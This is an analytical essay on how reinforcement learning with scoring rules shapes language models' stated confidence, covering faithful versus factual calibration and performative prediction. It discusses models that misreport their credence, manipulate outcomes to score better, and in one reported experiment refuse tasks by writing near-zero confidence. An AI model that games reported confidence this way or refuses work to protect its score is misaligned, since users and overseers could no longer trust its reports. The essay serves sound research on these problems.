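Developers can often tell whether training missed the optimum or the optimum itself is wrong by checking whether some simple alternative would score higher under the same reward. In Bereket and Leskovec's artificial task, a forecast of 0.99 for an event with a 70% chance has an average log score of −1.39, while a forecast of 0.7 would get −0.61, so GRPO missed a higher score that was available. But a model that states 0.81 because the checker rejects a tenth of its right answers already has the highest score it can get, and developers would need more reliable grades to find the error.

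## Does a calibrated report say what the model believes?

A calibrated report doesn't necessarily match what the model believes. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 in its answers to some kind of question, and 60% of those answers are correct. The next table gives the average Brier score for two possible reports. The middle column shows the average calculated from the model's credence, and the last shows the average that would be measured in training.

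| Stated confidence | Expected score at a credence of 0.9 | Average score over actual outcomes (p = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | **−0.09** | −0.33 |
| 0.6 | −0.18 | **−0.24** |

The classical theory of scoring rules is about the middle column. A forecaster who wants the best score can only go by their own credence, so they report 0.9, which is honest but wrong. Reinforcement learning works from the last column because it rewards reports by what actually happened. That pushes the model toward reporting 0.6, which is accurate but isn't truthful if its credence is still 0.9.

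(The classical theory also has a condition of its own. Carvalho (2015), in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, points out that it assumes a risk-neutral forecaster, which people often aren't. Someone who dislikes risk would shade a Brier-scored report toward 0.5, where right and wrong answers score the same. Training on a plain average of rewards has no such dislike.)

Training could close the gap in three ways, all of which earn the same reward. It could lower the model's credence to 0.6, or it could leave the credence unchanged and teach the model to report a lower number. It is also possible that the credence was already 0.6 and the model had learned to overstate it, in which case training on outcomes makes its reports more truthful.

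Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 in each of a set of answers, but reports 0.6 because only 60% of them are correct. A reader deciding whether to check an answer needs the 0.6 figure, whatever the model believes. The model's credence matters when it acts on its own answer, for example by deleting a file or skipping a search, because it may act as if it were 90% sure while telling its user 60%. If the model had learned to reduce every credence by a third, its reports would also be too low on new questions where 0.9 was accurate.

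In defense of scoring rules, a strictly proper rule favors a report that differs from the model's credence only when that credence is inaccurate, and the report it favors is then more accurate than the credence.

### Can anyone measure a credence?

To check whether a report is truthful, researchers need an estimate of credence that doesn't come from the report. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) consider it plausible that models have credences in the same sense as people, as internal states that help explain behavior. But they find the evidence inconclusive, and they argue that the usual ways of measuring credences might fail even if models have them.

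One way to estimate a model's credence is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. If 95 of 100 replies name David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club*, the estimated credence is 0.95. But the count depends on sampling settings such as temperature, which sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities. Two answers with probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1 become 69% and 31% at 0.5, and 55% and 45% at 2. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training and sampling from every possible token, but they know of no mechanism that would make the resulting frequencies track credence. The binary reward makes the estimate less reliable, because a model that has learned to always give its most likely answer will repeat that answer in every sample, however unsure it is.

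Another method is to ask the model whether a statement is true and read off the probability it assigns to the token "True". Keeling and Street object that this is the probability of a word, not of the proposition that Fincher directed the film.

A third method is to train a probe on the model's hidden states. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that a probe of a forecasting model had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. Forecasts stated at 0.93 were right only 70% of the time. But the probe was trained on outcomes, so its lower ECE doesn't establish that the model knew better than it said, as the title implies. In the example above, such a probe would also output 0.6, even if the model's credence were 0.9. The probe and the stated forecasts had nearly the same AUROC (about 0.76), so recalibrating the stated probabilities might have removed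 most of the miscalibration.

Other probes do find evidence about correctness in the hidden states that the stated confidence leaves out. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), probes raised AUROC by 0.09 to 0.15 on recall and logical reasoning, and the probe in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) also beat the stated number on both calibration and discrimination. These results don't show whether the model itself uses that evidence.

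Some of the evidence may come from the wording of the question. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) trained probes on five small Qwen2.5 models to predict whether repeated answers would agree. At the earliest layer where a probe worked, it did not beat a classifier that used only the words of the question in 12 of 24 combinations of model and task, including 9 of 11 on factual recall.

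They also elicited the models' confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing. In the last format, a right answer scored 1, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass scored 0, so answering has the higher expected score when credence is above two thirds. The rank correlations between formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. The models stated 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 responses, which leaves little variation to correlate. But they also passed on 26.8% of those same questions, which the lack of variation can't explain. Either the stated number wasn't their credence or they didn't act on their credence.

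### Two kinds of calibration

Researchers call a report *faithfully calibrated* if it matches the model's credence and *factually calibrated* if it matches the outcomes. In the example, a report of 0.9 is faithful and a report of 0.6 is factual, so no report can be both unless the credence changes. A reward that equally penalized the squared distances from 0.9 and 0.6 would be highest for a report of 0.75, which is neither faithfully nor factually calibrated.

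Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained for faithfulness alone. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions from PopQA and estimated the model's credence in each answer from how many of the others contradicted it. They then added a phrase to each answer to match its credence, such as "likely" for 0.55 to 0.70 or "very likely" for 0.80 to 0.90, and trained the model to imitate the results. The training data didn't indicate which answers were right. In the running example, this method would teach the model to report "very likely", while RLCR would teach it to report 0.6.

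Their faithfulness score is 1 minus the gap between how sure an answer sounds and how often the samples agree with it, averaged so that every level of agreement counts equally. A model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5. These are the results for OLMo2 13B when they worked the phrases into the sentences:

| Test set | Faithfulness before | When asked to hedge | After training | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
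|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 23.6% | 21.9% |
| Natural Questions | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 44.7% | 41.4% |
| TriviaQA | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 66.1% | 65.7% |

On PopQA, the model's mix of answers hardly changed, so training mostly altered its reports and not its beliefs, at least as measured by agreement among its answers. The trained model labelled about a third of its PopQA answers "impossible". When asked who directed *Two of Us*, it replied that it was unlikely to be Bryan Elsley, which may be faithful but doesn't say who the director was. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that a model that makes the same mistake every time will also call it "certain".

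Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, combined both kinds of calibration in one reward, along with accuracy and format. They also had the model predict how faithful its own confidence scores were. For responses of above-average faithfulness, they multiplied that part of the advantage by

1 + [1 − (predicted faithfulness − actual faithfulness)²].

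Training used 2,000 PopQA questions, and the results are averages over ten test sets. The Brier penalty in this study compares correctness with agreement among samples, not with stated confidence.

| Model | Training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| | Without self-prediction | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| | With self-prediction | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
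| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| | Without self-prediction | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| | With self-prediction | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

Both trained models beat GPT-5 (0.61) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70), even though the latter two had a prompt designed to improve faithfulness. Part of the gain may come from the extra weight on faithful responses rather than from self-prediction, because a prediction that is off by 0.3 still gets a multiplier of 1.91, compared with 2 for a perfect one.

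When training rewards a match between reports and answers, the model can also change how much its answers vary to fit its reports, as well as change its reports to fit its answers. Accuracy and the Brier penalty both changed, so the answers evidently did too. Unlike imitation, then, this method changes the model's beliefs.

### When the estimates of credence disagree

All of those faithfulness scores treat agreement among samples as the credence, but the same model can look fairly faithful or hardly faithful at all depending on how its credence is estimated. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared the confidence expressed in a model's written reasoning with three estimates: token probabilities, a measure that filters token probabilities through the hidden states, and agreement when the model rewrites each step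 ten times. Across whole reasoning traces, expressed confidence correlated with token probabilities at 0.63 but with agreement at only 0.10.

Gani and colleagues also tested models trained to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1. On graduate-level questions, the decisiveness of Llama-3.1-8B's wording fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while the estimate of its confidence from token probabilities rose from 0.74 to 0.79 and the estimate from hidden states rose from 0.84 to 0.89. They conclude that such training makes models sound more cautious without making the caution faithful. I would be careful about relying on the two internal estimates, because a phrase like "wait, let me check" can be very predictable as text even when the model is unsure of the mathematics.

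A model could use hedging words in its own way and still be understood, as long as it used them consistently. If "perhaps" always went with 80% agreement, for example, readers could learn to translate it. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, built a dictionary of such translations for each of 13 models. The average error was 0.08 to 0.16 on the task a dictionary came from and 0.12 to 0.29 on other tasks. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between phrase rankings on different tasks was 0.88, but it fell to 0.27 when they left out sentences with no hedge. The model consistently separated hedged sentences from unhedged ones, but was much less consistent in how it ranked the hedges.

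### Does internal confidence affect what a model does?

The best reason to care about a model's credence, and not just the number it states, is that credence may drive behavior. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tests this by changing activations inside Gemma 3 27B. The researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. They took 25 correct answers that it strongly preferred to abstaining and 25 that it only weakly preferred, and subtracted one group's average activations from the other's. They then added or subtracted the resulting vector while the model worked on new questions.

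Without the intervention, the model abstained 28.2% of the time. Pushing it hard toward low confidence raised that rate to 66.5%, and pushing it toward high confidence lowered the rate to 7.0%. In a statistical breakdown, shifts in confidence accounted for 67% of the effect, and a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision accounted for 26%.

The intervention clearly works, but the 67% is close to circular because the "shift in confidence" includes the probability of the abstain option, and the model abstains when that option is the most probable. The vector also comes from a contrast between answering and abstaining, so it might represent willingness to answer more than belief in the answer.

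Another part of the study avoids this problem by measuring confidence before the model could abstain. For each extra 0.1 of confidence, estimated from token probabilities, GPT-4o's later abstention rate was about 12 percentage points lower. Stated confidence and token-probability confidence correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4, and each helped to predict abstention in all four models tested. A probe of Gemma's activations from just before it answered could partly predict both measures. Once the activations were taken into account, neither measure did much to improve predictions of the other. The paper calls the two measures "lossy readouts" of a richer internal state. If that is right, training could correct the stated confidence that users see without changing everything the model acts on.

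### A changed belief or a new habit?

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) gives the most direct evidence on what outcome-based training changes. After training with the RLCR reward, the model's ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and its accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%.

Training changed the model's next-token probabilities mainly at the confidence digit and hardly at all during the reasoning. The overall geometry of the hidden states at that digit stayed almost the same in every layer. The measure of geometry can detect larger changes, since it showed drift in the later layers of a model trained to flag doubts in the middle of its reasoning.

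Guo and colleagues infer that the model already had a weak signal of its own reliability and learned to express it. If so, training made its reports more truthful, which is the hopeful possibility from the start of this section. But the comparison is equally consistent with the model having learned a new reporting habit. It also can't rule out a changed belief, because a credence might be encoded in one direction among thousands and change without much effect on the overall geometry.

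How much it matters whether a calibrated report matches the model's beliefs depends on what the report is used for. Anyone with the correct answers can check factual calibration without having access to the model's internals or settling whether models have credences. But a calibrated report can still differ from what the model believes. Keeling and Street cite a warning by Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. Calibration is also a property of groups of answers, so a model can be calibrated overall while misreporting its credence in each answer. The earlier model that reports 0.6 every time is perfectly calibrated, but if its credences are 0.9 on half of its questions and 0.3 on the other half, every report is wrong about its credence.

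Researchers could test whether training on outcomes changes a model's credence or only the number it writes. They would start with answers for which estimates made before training put the model's credence near 0.9, although only 60% are right. After training, they would let the model choose between answering and passing instead of asking it for a number. If a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and passing scores 0, answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right is above 0.75. A model whose credence has fallen to 0.6 should therefore pass, while one that has only learned to write "0.6" should still answer. Researchers could also offer a choice between a point if the answer is right and a lottery ticket with a 75% chance of a point, or let the model decide whether to spend points on a search. Training must not have rewarded any of these choices,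 or the model could have learned them as habits too.

The test needs some controls:

- The model must first make sensible choices when given the probabilities. Moon's small models mostly failed at this, and for them the result would mean nothing.
- A second copy of the model should learn only to write the lower numbers, by imitation, to show what a pure reporting habit looks like.
- Any probe or steering vector should come from before training and stay fixed. A probe retrained on outcomes would find 0.6 either way.

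If the trained model's choices match its new number and the copy's choices don't, the training has changed more than the report. If both models still choose as though they were 90% sure, the trained model has only learned to report a different number. Guo and colleagues compared a model before and after training but didn't test its choices this way, and Ghosh and colleagues compared numbers with choices but didn't train the models. An experiment that does both would take fairly little compute on a small model, provided the model passes the first control.

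## Is truthful reporting still optimal when the report changes the outcome?

Truthful reporting is usually not optimal when the report changes the outcome. A proper scoring rule makes the true probability the best report only if reporting it doesn't change that probability. John McCarthy listed this condition among his assumptions in 1956, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. The assumption is safe for rain but not for inflation, because a forecast of higher prices can lead people to buy goods early, which pushes prices up. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that forecasts also influence trades, so the assumption fails for share prices too.

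Researchers use the term *performative prediction* when a prediction changes the outcome it predicts. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), the name comes from the philosophical term "performative utterance", which means a statement that performs an act by being said, such as a promise.

### A worked case

Suppose a model states its confidence c before it attempts a task, and its chance of success is 0.2 + 0.5c, perhaps because it works more persistently after writing a high number.

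| Stated confidence | True chance of success | Expected squared error | Correctness reward minus squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | **0.20** | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | **0.40** |

Only a report of 0.4 is accurate, since c = 0.2 + 0.5c has no other solution. A report that is still accurate after it influences the outcome is called a *fixed point*.

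Neither reward favors truthful reporting. With p = 0.2 + 0.5c, the expected squared error is 0.2 + 0.1c, so a reward based on the Brier score alone is highest at c = 0, where the true chance of success is 0.2. An honest report of 0.4 has no calibration error, but the outcome is hard to predict when the chance of success is 40%, and the expected penalty is 0.24. Reporting 0 adds a calibration error of 0.04 but makes failure more likely, which reduces the unpredictable part of the penalty to 0.16 and the total to 0.20.

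Adding the correctness reward makes the total (0.2 + 0.5c) − (0.2 + 0.1c) = 0.4c, so the best report is 1, even though the true chance of being correct is then 0.7. The log score used alone also favors an inaccurate report, of about 0.18 when the true chance is about 0.29.

The report of 1 also produces the most successes, so a user who cares only about getting the task done might welcome it. But someone who relies on the number to decide which results to check would miss three failures in every ten tasks.

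### How far from the truth is the best report?

The general theory comes from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. Write f(c) for the true chance once the model has reported c. Any strictly convex function G gives a strictly proper rule, as explained earlier, and its expected score is now G(c) + (f(c) − c)G′(c). The slope of this in c is

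(f(c) − c) · G″(c) + f′(c) · G′(c).

The first term pushes the report towards accuracy, and the second is the gain from moving the outcome. The first term is zero at a fixed point, so a fixed point can be the best report only if the second term is also zero there. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for a smooth f drawn at random under fairly mild conditions, the probability that the best report is a fixed point strictly between the extremes is zero. They also show that for every strictly proper rule, there is a case where the best report is not the fixed point, even though the fixed point is unique and the report's influence is dampened.

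Setting the slope to zero gives the size of the error:

c − f(c) = f′(c) · G′(c) / G″(c).

For the Brier score, the right-hand side is f′(c) · (c − ½), so the error is at most half of the report's influence (the change in the true chance per unit change in the report). RLCR's reward corresponds to G(c) = c², which gives an error of f′(c) · c. This error can be twice as large as the Brier score's maximum, and it is always an overstatement when confidence helps performance. The fixed point is 0.4 throughout the next table.

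| Influence | Best report, Brier alone | True chance | Best report, RLCR reward | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.388 | 0.399 | 0.45 | 0.405 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.388 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.70 |

If the report only weakly influences the outcome, the influence does little harm under the Brier score, but under RLCR's reward even an influence of 0.25 leads the model to overstate its confidence by 15 points.

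Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts scored with the Brier score. With two outcomes and a straight-line f, the worst errors matched the theoretical bound for influences up to 0.5. They then generated 1,000 random cases with five outcomes, of which 948 finished computing. The average distance between the best report and the true probabilities was 0.10, equivalent to moving about 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. The strength of the influence correlated only loosely with the error (0.31), and the position of the fixed point mattered more. These toy cases show that sizeable errors are easy to produce, but they don't measure how often such errors arise in practice.

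There can also be several fixed points. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points, because each leads to a run with the probability it states. Under their formula for f, however, the expected Brier penalty is lowest for a forecast of 100%, which is slightly false because it causes a run with probability 94.6%. Its expected penalty is 0.054, compared with 0.078 for the best of the low forecasts.

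### Can a better rule or an audit fix it?

For two outcomes, a better scoring rule can make the best report as close to honest as the designer likes. The error depends on G′/G″, and choosing G′(c) = eᴷᶜ makes that ratio 1/K everywhere, so the error is at most the influence divided by K. In the worked case, K = 10 gives a best report of 0.50 when the true chance is 0.45, and K = 50 gives 0.42 when the true chance is 0.41. The designer needs to know only an upper limit on the influence, not the function f.

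With this rule, the penalty for a misreport varies enormously across the range of probabilities. With K = 50, a small misreport near 2/3 loses about 4,200 times as much as the same misreport near 1/2. A model trained with such a rule might learn almost nothing about probabilities in the middle of the range. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has the same defect, and that it grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. Some fixed points also still score better than others. In the bank example, a forecast near 90% would score best, although a mirror-image rule would give the best score to one near 10%.

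With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the report's influence on the outcome is weak, the error is at least proportional to that influence. Roughly speaking, G would have to curve sharply compared with its slope in every direction at once, which a convex function can do only in a small region. This impossibility applies to a forecast over several election candidates, but not to confidence in a single answer, which has only two outcomes, correct and wrong.

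Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had earlier considered adding audits, which penalize a forecaster found to have misreported. The worked case is an example of one of Chan's models, in which the true chance moves part of the way towards the forecast. If the expected audit penalty is half the squared distance between the report and 0.4, the best report under the Brier score rises from 0 to 0.3. If the penalty is five times the squared distance, the best report is 0.39. The best report never reaches 0.4, however large the multiple, because lowering the report slightly from 0.4 adds almost nothing to the penalty but still improves the score by moving the outcome. Chan proves that such audits do not make honesty optimal under any strictly proper rule, unless the true chance is 0, ½ or 1.

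Chan's remedy is to drop the scoring rule, pay the forecaster a fixed amount and rely on the audit alone. This makes honesty optimal, but the auditor has to detect how far the forecast was from the true probability, and an auditor who can do that has little need for a forecaster. Chan also says it is unclear how an audit would penalize an algorithm. In reinforcement learning, adding a penalty to the reward is easy, so knowing the true probability seems to be the harder requirement.

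Chan's other model shows why "truthful" needs a careful definition. In this model, extreme forecasts pull the chance of the event back towards ½, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay at home. Chan counts a forecast as truthful if it equals the chance before publication. If that chance is 0.9, publishing 0.9 lowers it to 0.64. Publishing a forecast of about 0.78 would instead make the chance match the forecast.

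### Forecasting each action separately

Sometimes no forecast can be right. Boeken and colleagues imagine that policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large Covid outbreak is above one half, and that distancing always prevents the outbreak. A high forecast then makes itself false, and so does a low one. (Oesterheld and colleagues avoid this by assuming that f has no jumps, which guarantees a fixed point.)

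A *conditional forecast* solves this problem by giving one probability for each action. "With distancing, no outbreak; without it, an outbreak" is correct whatever the policymakers do. This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through those actions. If the forecast also frightens people into staying at home, the problem returns. Boeken and colleagues concede that this assumption may be hard to justify in practice.

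Conditional forecasts also create a new way to cheat. Suppose a manager wants a project to succeed and can choose plan A, with a 50% chance of success, or plan B, with a 25% chance. If the forecaster is honest, the manager chooses A and the expected Brier score is −0.25. If the forecaster says A has a 20% chance, the manager chooses B and the expected score rises to −0.19. The lie about A is never scored because nobody tries A. Boeken and colleagues adapt this example from Othman and Sandholm (2010), and prove that ordinary scoring rules can't guarantee correct conditional forecasts in general.

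There are several ways out, each with its own assumptions:

- **Paying for results.** The forecaster receives whatever the project earns, plus a small Brier-type bonus for accuracy. Lying about A would now lose money. The designer has to know the manager's goals and a minimum gap between the values of the plans, so that the bonus never outweighs the choice of plan.
- **Removing the reward for easy predictions.** An honest forecast's Brier penalty is p(1 − p), which a manipulator tries to shrink. If several outcomes follow the same forecast, the designer can estimate this part and subtract it. With n outcomes for the chosen action, the remaining penalty is (share of successes − forecast)² − share × (1 − share)/(n − 1). The lie about A then gains nothing, but it loses nothing either.
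- **Choosing at random.** The manager gives every plan some chance and divides each score by the probability of the chosen plan, a method from Chen and colleagues (2011). The manager has to be willing to try bad plans occasionally.
- **Competition.** Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, scores two forecasters on the difference between their scores. Making the outcome easier to predict helps both equally, so neither gains by it.

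Suppose both competitors in the example report 20% for plan A. If one switches to an honest 50%, a manager who believes the more favorable forecast will choose A. The honest forecaster's expected score is then −0.25 and the other's is −0.34, a difference of 0.09 in favor of the honest forecaster. Hudson's proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities.

Hudson tested the idea with small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Ordinary training through the decision-maker's choice made forecasts more accurate for the chosen action but less accurate across all actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. Competitive scoring improved both kinds of accuracy and the decision-maker's results. It also removed manipulation that a network had already learned.

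### Optimizing the total effect or only the fit

Everything so far assumes a forecaster that maximizes its expected score, taking into account how its report affects the outcome. Training can instead treat each observed outcome as fixed and adjust the report toward one that would have scored better for that outcome.

In the worked case, the slope of the total Brier score is −0.1 at every c, so optimizing the total effect drives the report down to 0. If the training program instead treats the true chance p as fixed while it adjusts c, the slope is 2(p − c). Substituting p = 0.2 + 0.5c gives 0.4 − c, which is positive below 0.4 and negative above it, so the report settles at the fixed point, 0.4.

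Retraining from scratch in rounds has the same result. A model that starts by reporting 1 succeeds 70% of the time, so the next version reports 0.7. That version succeeds 55% of the time, and later reports go from 0.55 to 0.475 to 0.44, approaching 0.4. The report can stop changing only at a fixed point, where it equals the success rate it produces. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this retraining always reaches the fixed point if the influence is below 1. With f(c) = 1 − c, full retraining from a report of 0.8 would alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 forever, though small steps would settle at 0.5.

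Fit-only training makes reports accurate but not necessarily harmless. In the bank example, it neither favors nor discourages a run. It ends at a forecast of 10% if the initial forecast is below 60%, and at 90% if it is above 60%.

When ConfTuner trains a language model to report confidence, it treats the outcome as fixed, so it optimizes only how well the reported confidence fits that outcome. GRPO can also train confidence, but it reinforces whichever confidence reports earned more reward, including any reward a report earned by helping to cause the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues note that policy gradients in general optimize a report's total effect on the score, which includes its influence on the outcome.

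GRPO comes much closer to fit-only training with a small change to the reward: computing the Brier score against the group's success rate instead of each response's own outcome. In the worked case, suppose half of the responses in a group state 0.2 and the other half state 0.4. When each response is scored against its own outcome, stating 0.2 has the lower expected penalty (0.22 against 0.24). When the target is the group's success rate, which averages 0.35, stating 0.4 has the lower penalty, by 0.02. All responses in the group now share the same target, so a response gains little by changing its own outcome.

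Choices outside the training algorithm can also reintroduce the total effect. A developer who keeps whichever deployed forecaster has the best live Brier score will tend to select one whose forecasts make events predictable. Hudson adds that a model trained only on past events might still choose its forecasts for their effects once deployed, if it has learned to search for high-scoring predictions.

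### Where a language model writes its confidence

In RLCR, the model states its confidence after writing its answer. When a program grades only the answer, the stated confidence can't change the grade, so reporting the true probability is optimal again. (The model can still deliberately choose a wrong answer to make the grade predictable, which is a separate problem.) This protection disappears if the grader is a language model that also reads the confidence, or if low confidence triggers another attempt and the final answer is graded.

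If a model writes its confidence before its answer, that number becomes part of the text the model continues from, so it can influence the answer. Calibration tests might not reveal this. If a model stops early after writing 0.3 and reasons for longer after writing 0.7, both numbers could match how often its answers are correct.

Stating confidence before the answer has a practical use, because a program can then send hard questions to a stronger model before the first one has generated much text. In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics to state its confidence in about 10 tokens, before it began to answer. An RLCR model used about 840 tokens on mathematics problems before stating its confidence. Li and Wu's method scores the confidence against the group's success rate and gives the confidence tokens no credit for correct answers. By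 the reasoning above, this should remove most of the incentive to steer.

Accuracy was slightly higher than with RLCR on mathematics (49.9% against 49.0%) and 3 to 4 points higher on programming and factual questions. The early number separated right from wrong answers less well on mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.85, but slightly better on the other two. When Li and colleagues applied both rewards to the whole response, ECE on mathematics was 0.09, compared with 0.12 when the rewards were separated. If high numbers had strongly improved the answers, the joint reward should have made the model overconfident on mathematics.

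One of their experiments did end badly, when they trained a model for accuracy first and then on the confidence reward alone. The responses became much shorter, and the model began to write confidences such as 0.003 and then claim that it needed more information. That looks like the worked case under the Brier score, where reporting 0 is best. But the reward may have taught the model to refuse directly, with the low confidence only reflecting the refusal, so the experiment doesn't show that reporting low confidence caused the model to refuse.

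In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) compared stating confidence early with stating it late on mathematics problems, using the same training procedure for both. They also had the model state its confidence twice, scoring the early number against the group's success rate and the late one against the response's own outcome.

| Position of the confidence | 7B accuracy | AUROC | ECE | 30B accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
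|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None trained (binary reward) | 78.9% | 0.50 | 0.211 | 83.3% | 0.53 | 0.162 |
| Before the answer | 80.1% | 0.68 | 0.070 | 82.8% | 0.51 | 0.023 |
| After the answer (RLCR) | 78.6% | 0.75 | 0.092 | 82.6% | 0.81 | 0.029 |
| Both, measured after | 78.0% | 0.81 | 0.028 | 81.7% | 0.80 | 0.022 |

Here the correctness reward did train the early number, so if that number strongly influenced the outcome, training should have pushed it well above the success rate. Instead, the 30B model seems to have written nearly the same number every time, close to its average accuracy. This suggests that the influence is weak, but the evidence is tentative because Finlay and colleagues picked the training checkpoint partly for its low ECE on these same questions, and because a number that hardly varies provides little training signal about the effects of other numbers.

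AI agents provide another indirect check. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained agents to state their confidence at the first step, after choosing an action but before seeing its result. Training raised AUROC across all attempts from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, but AUROC among attempts at the same task stayed at chance. If stating high confidence made attempts succeed, the more confident attempts at a task should have succeeded more often. The within-task estimates were imprecise (0.45 to 0.60), so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

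None of these three studies ran a direct test, though one would be simple. Researchers could insert 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 into the confidence field, let the model continue, and measure how often it succeeds. The results would trace out f(c), and a flat line would mean that the early number does not affect success.

### When people act on the number

A model's stated confidence can't change whether a treaty was signed in 1842, but it can change events that haven't happened yet. Training on questions whose outcomes are already recorded avoids this problem, but training on a deployed model's own results doesn't, because its forecasts may have influenced them. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) describes a similar loop in self-evolving language model systems, where updating the model also changes the data it later learns from.

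Suppose a coding agent's changes work 60% of the time without review. Developers review low-confidence changes more carefully and fix the problems they find, so when the agent reports confidence c, the finished code works with probability 0.95 − 0.35c. Fit-only training on the finished code would settle at a confidence of 0.70. That confidence is accurate for the finished code, but a developer deciding whether to review a change needs to know that it would fail 40% of the time without review.

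A conditional forecast would give the useful figure, the chance that the change works if nobody reviews it. To score this forecast, the team would have to leave some changes unreviewed and choose them at random. If developers skipped reviews only when the model's confidence was high, the model could avoid being scored on doubtful changes by reporting low confidence. Random selection prevents this, but the team would sometimes ship code that the model had marked as likely to fail. The team could instead run those changes in a test environment, provided the tests catch the same failures as real use.

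## Is truthfulness still the best policy when the report shapes the belief?

"Report what you believe" stops being useful advice when rewarding a report also changes the underlying belief. The model with a credence of 0.9 in a set of answers, 60% of which are correct, is an example. If its credence doesn't change, only a report of 0.9 is truthful. If its credence changes to match its report, then 0.9, 0.6 and even 0.1 can all be truthful, because the model comes to believe whichever number it has learned to report.

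Daoust and Côté-Bouchard, in *Epistemic Consequentialism, Veritism, and Scoring Rules*, distinguish scoring people to reveal what they know from scoring them to measure how accurate their credences are. Scoring can reveal a belief only if the belief already existed and the scoring doesn't change it. When the reward changes the credence, the score can only measure accuracy, and training in effect selects beliefs that score well.

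Philosophers have studied what someone should believe if they could choose their credences purely for accuracy. They call this *epistemic decision theory* because it applies the theory of rational choice to beliefs, with adopting a credence as the option and accuracy as the payoff. People can rarely choose their beliefs this way, but reinforcement learning, if it changes a model's credences at all, comes much closer to selecting them for accuracy.

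### Bob, Alice and Emily

The best-known test cases come from the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who published them in 2013. In each of them, a belief changes the facts.

In *Leap*, Bob is about to jump across a chasm. Confidence helps him, and his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. In *Promotion*, Alice's boss is insecure and prefers employees who lack confidence. Alice can't fake a lack of confidence, and her chance of promotion is 1 minus her credence that she will get it.

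If x is the credence, Bob's expected squared error is

x(1 − x)² + (1 − x)x² = x(1 − x),

and Alice's is (1 − x)(1 − x)² + x · x² = (1 − x)³ + x³.

| Credence | Bob's chance | Bob's expected error | Alice's chance | Alice's expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | **0.25** |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
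| 1 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 1 |

Bob's credence matches his chance whatever he believes, but he gets the best score by being certain of either success or failure. Alice gets her best score at 0.5, the only credence that matches her chance.

*Imps* is the troubling case. Emily sees a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse and can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten will come out to play with probability 1 − 0.5x. If Emily believes her eyes, each has a 0.5 chance of coming out, and her best credence that any given one will is 0.5. If she convinces herself that the grass is empty, all ten are certain to come out, and she can be certain that they will.

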